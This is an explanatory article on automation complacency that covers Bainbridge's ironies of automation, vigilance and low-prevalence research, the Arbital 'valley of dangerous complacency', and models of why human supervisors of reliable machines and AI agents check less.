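# Partial automation that people stop watching: why attention falls as reliability rises, and what designers can do

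## What partial automation asks of people

In partial automation, a machine does most of a task while a person watches it and steps in when it fails. For example, a driver on a motorway can switch on a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a steady distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver's hands and feet then have little to do, but the driver is still responsible for the car. If the system follows an old lane marking towards a barrier at some roadworks, the driver has to notice and take the wheel, perhaps within two or three seconds. A pilot watching an autopilot has much the same job, as does a clinician who reviews a program's reading of a scan or a programmer who approves the commands an AI agent proposes to run. All of them are supervisors, meaning people who watch a machine or approve its actions.

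As engineers improve the machine, its supervisor has less to do but must still notice failures, which become rarer. People are bad at watching for events that almost never happen, so supervisors tend to pay less attention as the machine gets better.

How well a supervisor and a machine perform together depends on the machine's reliability and the supervisor's detection rate. Reliability is the share of the machine's actions that are correct without human help. The detection rate is the share of the machine's failures that the supervisor notices in time to correct. Together they determine the uncorrected failure rate, which is the share of all actions that are wrong and not corrected. If a machine errs once in 100 actions and its supervisor catches nine errors in ten, one action in 1,000 is left uncorrected. Higher reliability lowers that rate only if the detection rate does not fall too far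 in response.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its central irony is that a more advanced control system may depend more heavily on its human operator, the opposite of what one would expect.

On her account, the trouble begins when a designer sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate the role. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. They can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the rest, often with little thought given to the support a person would need to do them. The operator's two remaining general duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced,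 when it goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires practised skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer points of timing and force, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a novice. The operator may then make the output swing and struggle to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing it. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

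Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and has to act on very little information.

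Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible. Citing research on vigilance (sustained watching for rare signals), she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers can require a written log, but she observed that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, because it keeps compensating for the drift until the drift is beyond control.

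Her most far-reaching objection concerns machines that do the job better than the people checking them. If a computer decides faster than a person can, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen. A supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why a human should decide whether its results are acceptable.

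Bainbridge described the job left to the operator as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

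The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and it has remained influential. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 citations of it by November 2016. Its argument applies to cars with some adjustment. A driver has seconds to respond where a plant operator may have minutes, and drivers have no employer to train them in a simulator. But most owners of self-steering cars still drive by hand for part of the week, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of someone who only watches.

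### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and decide when to step in. At level 3, the car also watches the road under certain conditions, and the driver may attend to something else but must be ready to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as a particular district or fair weather. In Bainbridge's terms, a level 2 driver has both leftover duties, monitoring and taking over. A level 3 driver has only the second, and at level 4 neither duty remains while the car stays within its limits.

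These levels divide responsibility and do not measure reliability. A level 2 system could drive thousands of kilometres without a mistake, and its driver would still have to watch the whole way. On nearly every trip, a very good level 2 car and a level 4 car look the same from the driver's seat.

### The Valley of Dangerous Complacency

A system can work often enough for people to let down their guard while remaining dangerous enough to need their full vigilance. A short article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), gave this situation a name in its title, *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*. The article illustrates it with three imaginary cars.

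One car makes the correct decision 99% of the time. Its driver has to grab the wheel every day or so, and therefore stays alert and in practice. A second car is always correct, so its driver can safely relax. A third car is correct 99.99% of the time and needs rescuing on one day in 100 (the figures imply about 100 decisions a day). Watching this car feels pointless because it seems safe, so the driver's attention wanders and skills get rusty, and after a couple of months the car crashes. According to the article, a 99.99% reliable system can therefore be worse than a 99% reliable one, although safety starts to improve again with enough further reliability.

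Bainbridge already described both causes of the crash, inattention and lost practice. Bainbridge argued that the leftover duties get harder as the machine takes over more of the work, which is compatible with fewer accidents overall. The Arbital article makes the much stronger claim that accidents can become more frequent. A complacency valley is a range of reliability in which a more reliable machine has a higher rate of uncorrected failures, because attention falls faster than failures do. For the two imperfect cars, this holds only if the driver of the 99% car misses almost nothing. The article gives no data, so the three cars are best read as a thought experiment about how such a valley could arise.

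The article has no named author or date. According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote much of Arbital's best material around 2015 to 2017, and LessWrong later imported it. The imported copy of the article, *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, has one reader comment from about 2015 or 2016, so the article is at least that old. It is listed under a broader article, "AI safety mindset", which an index of Arbital pages credits to Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. He is therefore the most likely author, but this is unconfirmed.

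The article draws a comparison with the "uncanny valley" of robotics. Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor, proposed in a 1970 essay that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but that their empathy turns abruptly into revulsion when it comes close to a lifelike appearance and falls short. The authorised English translation is *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012). *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012) traces the English phrase to a 1978 book on robots by Jasia Reichardt.

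The complacency valley has the same shape as Mori's uncanny valley, in that more of a desirable quality makes things worse before it makes them better, but the comparison is otherwise misleading. Mori's curve tracks how a robot feels to people, while the complacency valley concerns how safe a machine is with a person in charge of it. An almost-human robot makes people uneasy, which at least alerts them that something is off, whereas an almost-perfect car makes its driver comfortable enough to stop watching. A carmaker therefore could not find a complacency valley by asking customers how they like the car, since their satisfaction might keep rising as safety falls.

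At about the same time, in May 2016, the transport analyst Sam Abuelsamid applied Mori's phrase to vehicle automation in a different sense, to describe a problem of too little trust. In *Does Vehicle Automation Need to Overcome the Uncanny Valley to Succeed?* (2016), he reported that driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, mostly worked well but still made too many errors in normal use for a driver to trust them completely. He worried that consumers would never accept automated driving unless engineers got past this stage, and cited a University of Michigan survey in which nearly half of respondents wanted no self-driving capability at all. In the Arbital scheme, Abuelsamid was driving something like the 99% car, whose regular mistakes keep the driver awake. The improvement he hoped for could, on the way to full reliability, produce a car whose mistakes are too rare to do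 so.

### Four terms for what goes wrong

Researchers have several easily confused terms for the ways a supervisor can fail. The example of the car heading for the barrier at the roadworks helps to distinguish them.

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. A driver who would spot a stray lane marking ten minutes into a journey may miss it after an hour. The effect also occurs without automation, for example in a lookout on a ship at night.

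Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. It develops through experience with a machine that keeps working, and a driver can already be complacent when a trip begins. Whether someone is complacent depends on how much checking the machine needs as well as how much the person does. A driver who ignores the 99.99% car is complacent, but one who ignores Arbital's perfect car is not, even though both behave the same way and, on most days, get the same results.

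Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. A driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign makes an error of commission. One who sees brake lights ahead but waits because the collision warning has not sounded makes an error of omission. A biased supervisor may have all the evidence in view but gives it too little weight, whereas a complacent one fails to gather it. A missed failure can involve both, and some researchers have proposed treating them as a single phenomenon.

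A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer have the skill, or the knowledge of the current situation, needed to take control. This can lead to a bad outcome even when they notice the failure. A driver might look up and see a barrier, not know whether the next lane is free, and turn the wheel too hard. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in an operator who is out of practice and must steady a plant without warning.

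A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. A rest break should help with a vigilance decrement, but it doesn't reduce the complacency that comes from a long record of trouble-free trips. Practising emergency manoeuvres prepares a driver to take the wheel, but doesn't make the driver more likely to be looking at the road.

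## How reliable machines lower human attention

People who supervise reliable machines miss failures partly because long watches tire them and partly because they are unprepared for rare events. They also learn from a machine's good record that they can look elsewhere, which is sometimes a sensible use of their time. Psychologists have mostly studied these causes separately, with different tasks and different people. Their experiments therefore cannot show how much each cause contributes when a driver misses a barrier at roadworks, but they suggest that each can lower detection largely on its own.

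### Time on watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could usefully watch a screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, called the clock test. A person watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second, and had to press a key when it jumped two steps. These double jumps came at irregular intervals, 12 in each half-hour, or about one in every 150 movements. A session lasted two hours.

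In Mackworth's 1948 results, participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate barely moved, reaching 28% in the last half-hour of the two-hour session, so the overall decline in performance was moderate. Bainbridge's remark that nobody can watch an uneventful display for much more than half an hour comes from this line of research. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely kept up their early performance, and so did people who heard after each signal whether they had caught it.

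In a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that attention falls because sustained watching uses up a limited mental resource, not because watching is so easy that the mind goes idle. People who have just finished a vigilance task rate its mental workload as high, and questionnaires taken before and after show them becoming less engaged and more distressed. Ultrasound measurements also show that blood flow in the main arteries of the brain slows over the session as detection falls, but stays steady in people who look at the same display with no task to do. If the reviewers are right, a driver who hands the steering to a machine has swapped one kind of work for another. Other psychologists still think that monotony lets the mind drift, and recent evidence on rare targets gives their view some support.

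Researchers have found the same decline in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, run semi-automated trains and control industrial processes. But time spent watching cannot alone explain why more reliable machines get less attention. The clock test gave participants no machine to trust, and its signals came 24 times an hour, far more often than a good autopilot fails.

### Rare failures

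In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for target objects in crowded pictures, somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. A supervisor who reviews every output of a machine that is right 99% of the time is searching for errors at 1% prevalence.

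Researchers have replicated the effect many times but disagree about its cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that people often see the rare target but press the wrong key because they have fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". They had 20 young adults search for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. In the longest block, 2% of 1,000 pictures contained a tool. Half of the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without this key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures had one, and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with ten people. Their first answers had missed 27% of the rare tools, close to the other group's 31%, but they corrected many of these mistakes a moment later.

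An undo button might therefore help a supervisor doing fast, repetitive reviews catch many of the failures they first missed. It would not help a driver, or a programmer who has just approved an irreversible command. It also may not work when the target is hard to recognise. When Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later gave people a similar chance to correct themselves in a more realistic baggage search, the searchers still missed many rare targets.

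Hasty key presses are also unlikely to explain radiologists' mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. They expected rarity to matter little in radiology, and cited a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues that found it had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session in which cancer was common. According to a news report on the experiment, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the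 clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. A test session differs from a working day in ways other than prevalence, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result shows that a laboratory session full of positive cases can overstate how well experts will do at work.

Detection can get much worse when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which probably explains some of the difference. A supervisor whose machine fails in a new way each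 time also has little chance to learn what its failures look like.

#### The threshold for saying "yes"

One explanation for the effect is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, makes this precise. Suppose each X-ray produces some level of suspicion in the person reading it. Harmless images average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap, so the reader has to choose a threshold and say "yes" to anything above it.

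If a proportion *p* of the images is dangerous and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln((1 − *p*)/*p*),

where *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, here 2. When half the images are dangerous, the best threshold is 1. The reader then misses 16% of the dangerous images and raises a false alarm on 16% of the harmless ones. When one image in 100 is dangerous, the best threshold rises to about 3.3. The reader now makes a mistake on fewer than 1% of all images, but misses about 90% of the dangerous ones.

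The reader's eyesight and skill are the same in both cases, and raising the threshold when targets are rare is correct if all mistakes are equally bad. In baggage or cancer screening, though, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at 1% prevalence goes back down to 1. But people seem to raise their threshold when targets become rare even when the experimenter or the job makes clear that misses matter more. In a 2007 experiment with simulated baggage, Wolfe and colleagues lowered the prevalence of guns and knives from 50% to 2%, and most of the resulting rise in misses came from a higher threshold.

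When something becomes rare, feedback can affect whether people become stricter or laxer about identifying it. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people single dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. When people were told after each answer whether it was right, they became stricter about what they called blue. Without feedback, they became laxer and called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The pattern held across 51 people, and a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just done the version with feedback did not become laxer without it.

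Lyu and colleagues think that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less. People without feedback, they think, notice only that they are saying "yes" less often than before, and compensate by saying it more readily. Supervisors at work probably get feedback mainly about false alarms, because someone who stops a machine unnecessarily usually finds out at once, whereas a missed failure may come to light weeks later or never. If they respond as people did in the feedback condition, they would raise their threshold for stopping the machine.

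Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants received none and still missed more of the rare tools. Someone searching a crowded picture, unlike someone judging one dot, also has to decide when to stop looking. In their experiment, people answered about a quarter of a second faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a successful detection.

#### Mind wandering

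The newest explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop thinking about the task. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search online for a T among L shapes over 1,420 trials. The T was present on half of the trials for one group and on 10% for the other. On a quarter of the trials, participants then reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the drop was larger in the group with rare targets. In most of the statistical comparisons, adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering did little to improve its predictions.

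Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains the entire effect, because the best models only slightly outperformed the others and two decades of other work would be hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They also suspect that the questions drew people's attention back to the task, in which case the experiment understates the influence of mind wandering.

Another problem is that the group with rare targets reported clearly more mind wandering only on trials that contained a target, and participants could not have known in advance which trials those were. Finding a T, or sensing that they had missed one, may have changed how they judged their own attention afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss rare targets when their minds wander, but weaker evidence that the rarity of targets causes mind wandering.

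### Learned trust and competing work

In the experiments on vigilance and rarity, people themselves searched for the signals. Supervisors usually have a machine that searches or acts for them, and they only have to catch its errors. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this arrangement.

Forty people took part in an experiment using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main condition, participants used manual controls to keep a marker on target and managed the aircraft's fuel. Meanwhile, an automatic routine watched the engine gauges for malfunctions and dealt with those it detected. Participants had to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed. They did these tasks for four 30-minute sessions.

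For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 87.5% of malfunctions) or low (56.25%). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose routine kept changing.

The constant low-reliability routine is the most informative case. It left nearly half of all malfunctions to the person, so failures were common and the routine deserved little trust. Yet people monitored constant routines poorly at both levels of reliability. Plausibly, they form a habit of how often to glance at the gauges, based on their early experience, and stop revising it when nothing seems to change. A routine that is sometimes good and sometimes bad keeps them from settling into such a habit. The experiment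 therefore shows that attention falls when a machine's reliability is constant, which is somewhat different from showing that it falls when reliability is high.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) came closer to testing high reliability itself. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers compared systems that were from around 87% to more than 99% reliable. They also tested whether participants noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants were generally worse at detecting failures when the system was more reliable, when the display was more complex, and when they trusted the system more. When a system is very reliable, though, an experimenter cannot tell whether a person missed a failure because failures were rare or because earlier success had built trust, and the two nearly always occur together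 outside the laboratory.

#### Why other work matters

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch. These people caught nearly all of the automated routine's failures, whether its reliability was constant or varied. The same routine with the same faults led to complacency only when people had other tasks to do as well.

People may miss the failures because checking the gauges takes their attention away from other work. If they look away from the tracking task, the marker drifts and they see the mistake immediately, whereas skipping a look at the gauges usually has no consequence because the routine has dealt with any malfunction. Every skipped check that turns out fine makes the next one easier to skip. A person with no other task gains nothing by looking away from the gauges, and so has no reason to form this habit. The gauges' position off to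 one side of the screen, where a busy person would overlook them, is a weaker explanation, because people still missed the failures when Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre in 1997.

Mackworth's participants also had only one task, and their detection did fall, but their signals were different. A double jump of the pointer was over in a moment, while a faulty engine gauge stayed out of range for several seconds, so a brief lapse of attention mattered less with the gauges. The gauges also went wrong often enough to keep people occupied.

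In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor automation that failed once in a 30-minute session, either near the beginning or near the end. Most people who had only a simple monitoring task noticed the failure. Among people who were also flying the simulated aircraft, only about half did, and they were more likely to miss a late failure than an early one. Time on watch and competing work appear to have had additive effects on how often people missed the failure. A single failure is also much closer to what a driver or pilot faces than a dozen an hour.

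A car that steers itself removes one task that competes with monitoring, but it also frees the driver to attend to a phone, passengers or their own thoughts, most of which are more rewarding than an empty road. The laboratory result gives little reason to expect that freeing a supervisor from other duties will keep their attention on the machine, unless something also prevents them from finding other things to do.

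### Whether looking less is a mistake

The word "complacency" implies that the supervisor has done something wrong, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. They argued that no one can look at everything all the time, so a good supervisor checks each instrument as often as its behaviour warrants, and checks a very reliable one rarely. Even a supervisor who follows the best possible schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the person was complacent. To prove that, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checked less often. Moray later called supervisors who check at the optimal rate "eutactic" and those who check too often "sceptical".

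This objection applies to the 1993 experiment, in which the researchers counted detected failures but did not track where people looked. Nasrin Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker in 2004. Taking up Moray's point, they argued that it was premature to call the original group complacent, because nobody had specified how often participants should have looked at the gauges, given the demands of the other two tasks.

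A more reliable machine can produce more uncorrected failures even when the person supervising it makes no error of judgement. Suppose a programmer approves actions that an AI agent proposes. Checking an action takes one minute and always reveals any error, while an error that gets through takes 500 minutes to repair. If the agent is right 99% of the time, approving without checking leads to an average of five minutes of repairs per action, so the programmer should check everything. If the agent improves to 99.9%, that average falls to half a minute, so the programmer should stop checking. The programmer then spends half as much time per action, but the uncorrected failure rate rises from zero to one action in 1,000.

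That conclusion depends on who is harmed by the failures. A programmer who has to repair the damage can reasonably accept some of it, but a driver who looks away also puts passengers and pedestrians at risk, and so should check more often than the driver's own interests would justify. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows the error rate. Someone who has seen 200 correct actions in a row cannot tell a machine that fails once in 300 actions from one that fails once in 30,000, yet with the same effort per check and harm per failure, they should check the first machine every time and the second one never.

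In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey accepted much of the criticism. They defined complacency as monitoring that falls below some standard and visibly affects performance, so a missed failure is not enough to show it. They also described it as a way of dividing attention between tasks, which a person may adopt for sensible reasons, rather than as a character flaw. But they did not accept that researchers need a complete theory of optimal checking before they can use the concept, since such a theory is hard to construct for any realistic job.

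They pointed to experiments that had found workable standards. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would have to look up to verify each diagnosis, and used these as the standard for checking. Participants tended to look up fewer readings than the standard required. With this standard, researchers can measure how much people check separately from whether they happen to catch a failure. It does not fully answer Moray, because verifying everything might still be more than an ideal supervisor would do.

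Parasuraman and Manzey also pointed out that people can look at the right information and still miss the problem. In experiments with decision aids, some participants called up the readings that contradicted the aid and followed its advice anyway. A theory about how often people should look does little to explain such cases, because these participants did look. Mind wandering, which Dewis and colleagues recorded, is a related problem, since someone whose mind is elsewhere can still pass any test of how often they look at the screen.

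Moray's side has the stronger argument about blame, because most of the early experiments could not show that anyone had behaved unreasonably. A pedestrian is in the same danger whether the driver's inattention was careless or well calculated, but the distinction affects which remedy will work. Telling people to pay attention might help those who check less than they would choose to if they thought about it. It gives no reason to change to someone who has correctly worked out that checking is not worth the effort. That person will check more only if checking takes less effort or failures have worse consequences.

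### What expertise, instructions and warnings change

Experts are better than novices at recognising a failure when they look at it, but they are not immune to these effects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites findings that trained radiologists and airport security officers miss more targets when targets are rare, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that automation complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. In signal detection theory, training should increase *d′*, the distance between the harmless and dangerous cases, but it does not obviously stop the threshold from moving when dangerous cases become rare.

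General warnings seem to do little. Fleck and Mitroff told participants before the experiment that tools would usually be rare and that they should resist automatic "no" answers. A notice on the screen repeated the prevalence before every 200 trials. Participants without the correction key still missed 31% of the rare tools. Researchers who study the effect write in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this behaviour, and that reminding themselves how important the search is does not help. They estimate that about half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because cancer is rare.

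Stronger interventions have also mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, which is similar to planting errors for a supervisor to find. The bursts also led to more false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without improving their ability to tell targets from harmless objects.

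The two-person search failed, which is a bad sign for organisations that respond to a missed failure by adding a second reviewer. Failures are equally rare for both reviewers, and each may count on the other to catch them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also reports automation bias in both teams and individuals, and finds that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Giving people specific information about the machine looks more promising than telling them to be careful. In another experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that the automation's reliability depended on its maintenance, so they could tell when it was more likely to fail. These participants detected more of its failures than people who weren't told this, and did no worse on their other tasks. They could focus their limited attention on the automation when failures were most likely.

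Seeing an aid fail can also lead people to check it more. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, some participants had seen the diagnostic aid give wrong answers during training, while others had only been told that it might. Those who had seen it fail looked up more of the readings afterwards. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, a minority of participants followed it, and those who had seen it fail in training were about as likely to do so as the others.

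## When a more reliable machine makes the result worse

Supervisors tend to watch a more reliable machine less closely, but there are also fewer failures to miss. If the machine fails a tenth as often and its supervisor misses twice the share of its failures, the rate of uncorrected failures still drops by 80%. For that rate to rise, the share missed would have to grow more than tenfold.

### How steeply attention has to fall

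If *r* is the machine's reliability and *d*(*r*) is the supervisor's detection rate at that reliability, the uncorrected failure rate is

*U*(*r*) = (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*(*r*)).

This is a simple model for illustration, not an established law of supervision. The accounting behind it is common, though, and Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same accounting for workers who check an AI's output. An increase in reliability raises *U* only where

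(1 − *r*) × (the fall in *d* per unit of *r*) > 1 − *d*.

The left side measures the extra failures that get through because the supervisor catches a smaller share. The right side measures the failures that would have got through but no longer happen. Two machines are easier to compare using the miss rate, 1 − *d*. The more reliable machine gives a worse result only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

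The detection rates in this example are invented:

| Reliability | Detection rate | Failures per 100,000 actions | Caught | Uncorrected | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| 99.9% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.0006 |
| 99.99% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.00008 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability cuts failures tenfold, but the miss rate rises twelvefold, from 5% to 60%, so people miss slightly more failures overall. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts failures tenfold again, but the miss rate rises only from 60% to 80%, so people miss far fewer.

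A valley therefore requires a supervisor who was attentive to begin with. If someone already misses half of a machine's failures, their miss rate can at most double, so any improvement that more than halves the failure rate must make the result safer. The miss rate of someone who misses only 5% can rise as much as twentyfold.

A valley ends, at the latest, when the machine's own failure rate drops below the old *U*. The uncorrected failure rate can never exceed the machine's own failure rate, so beyond that point the new machine is safer even if nobody watches it. In the example, the 99% machine and its supervisor let through 50 failures in 100,000 actions. Any machine that is more than 99.95% reliable lets through fewer, even with no supervisor.

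The detection rate can fall even when attention does not. Engineers may fix the most obvious failures first, leaving the ones that are hard to spot. Suppose that, of the first machine's 1,000 failures, they remove 900 that the supervisor would have caught. The supervisor still misses 50 of the remaining 100, so the detection rate drops from 95% to 50% even though the supervisor is watching as closely as before, and *U* stays the same. An improvement that only removes failures cannot raise *U* unless the supervisor becomes worse at catching those that remain.

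In most laboratory results on inattention, people's miss rate rises far too little for a more reliable machine to make the overall result worse. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made targets 50 times rarer, the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so the share of all pictures in which someone missed a target fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. Bailey and Scerbo found that people detected failures less well with more reliable systems, but going from 87% to 99% reliability cuts failures by a factor of 13. More failures could go unnoticed at 99% than at 87% only if people had missed fewer than 8% of the failures of the 87% system.

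In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored a constant routine about equally poorly at both levels of reliability, so the more reliable routine left about 8% of malfunctions uncorrected and the less reliable one about 29%. A routine that switched between the two levels left only about 6%, although it was less reliable on average than the better constant routine. This is the closest the experiment came to showing a more reliable machine producing a worse result, and the difference came from the changes in reliability rather than from low reliability itself.

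### The Arbital cars in numbers

In the Arbital thought experiment, the 99% car needs rescuing about once a day and the 99.99% car about once in 100 days. Suppose that every missed rescue leads to a crash, and that the driver of the 99.99% car has stopped watching altogether. That car then crashes once in 100 days on average, with a 45% chance of a crash in the first 60 days, which fits the article's "couple of months". The 99% car is safer only if its driver catches more than 99% of its failures. If the driver of the 99.99% car still catches half of its failures, that threshold rises to 99.5%.

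That is far better than people did in the flight simulations when they had other work to do. But a car heading for a barrier is easier to notice than a faulty gauge, and the driver has a stronger reason to notice it. If a car failed once a day and its driver caught only 99% of the failures, the driver would crash three or four times a year and soon stop using the car.

A more realistic driver of the 99% car might miss one failure in 10,000, and so crash about once in 27 years. The 99.99% car would crash more often than that if its driver missed more than 1% of its failures. The Arbital story is therefore plausible if people supervise the less reliable machine almost perfectly. Driving may be one of the few jobs where they do, because the failures are visible and the person watching is in danger.

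### Attention as a choice

Economists treat attention as something people choose to give, depending on the time and effort it takes and what they gain from it. The programmer who stops checking an agent once it is right 99.9% of the time is making this kind of choice.

A 2020 paper by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans examines whether an organisation should give the final decision to a person or an AI. In their model, the person must make an effort to learn more about the options, and has little reason to do so if the AI will probably decide well anyway. An organisation that needs the person's effort may therefore do better to give that person the final say, or even to invest less in the AI's reliability. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

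Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which an employer has to pay more to get someone to check an AI as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin and colleagues prove a more general version, and a simple example based on their model shows how it works.

Suppose a worker reviews an AI's outputs and chooses an effort level, *e*, between 0 (accepting everything) and 1 (checking completely). This effort catches a share *e* of the AI's errors and costs the worker *e*²/2 dollars' worth of time and trouble, so a complete check costs 50 cents. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays *R* dollars for each output that ends up correct. Effort affects the worker's pay only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability *p*. The marginal benefit of effort is therefore an expected *pR* dollars and its marginal cost is *e* dollars, so the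 worker's best choice is *e* = *pR*, up to the maximum of 1.

If the AI errs 1% of the time, the employer has to pay $50 for every correct output to get an effort of one half, which costs the worker only 12.5 cents. If the AI errs 0.1% of the time, the employer has to pay $500. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that is linear in accuracy, including random spot checks, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p* as the error rate *p* falls. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, might slow the growth. But as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

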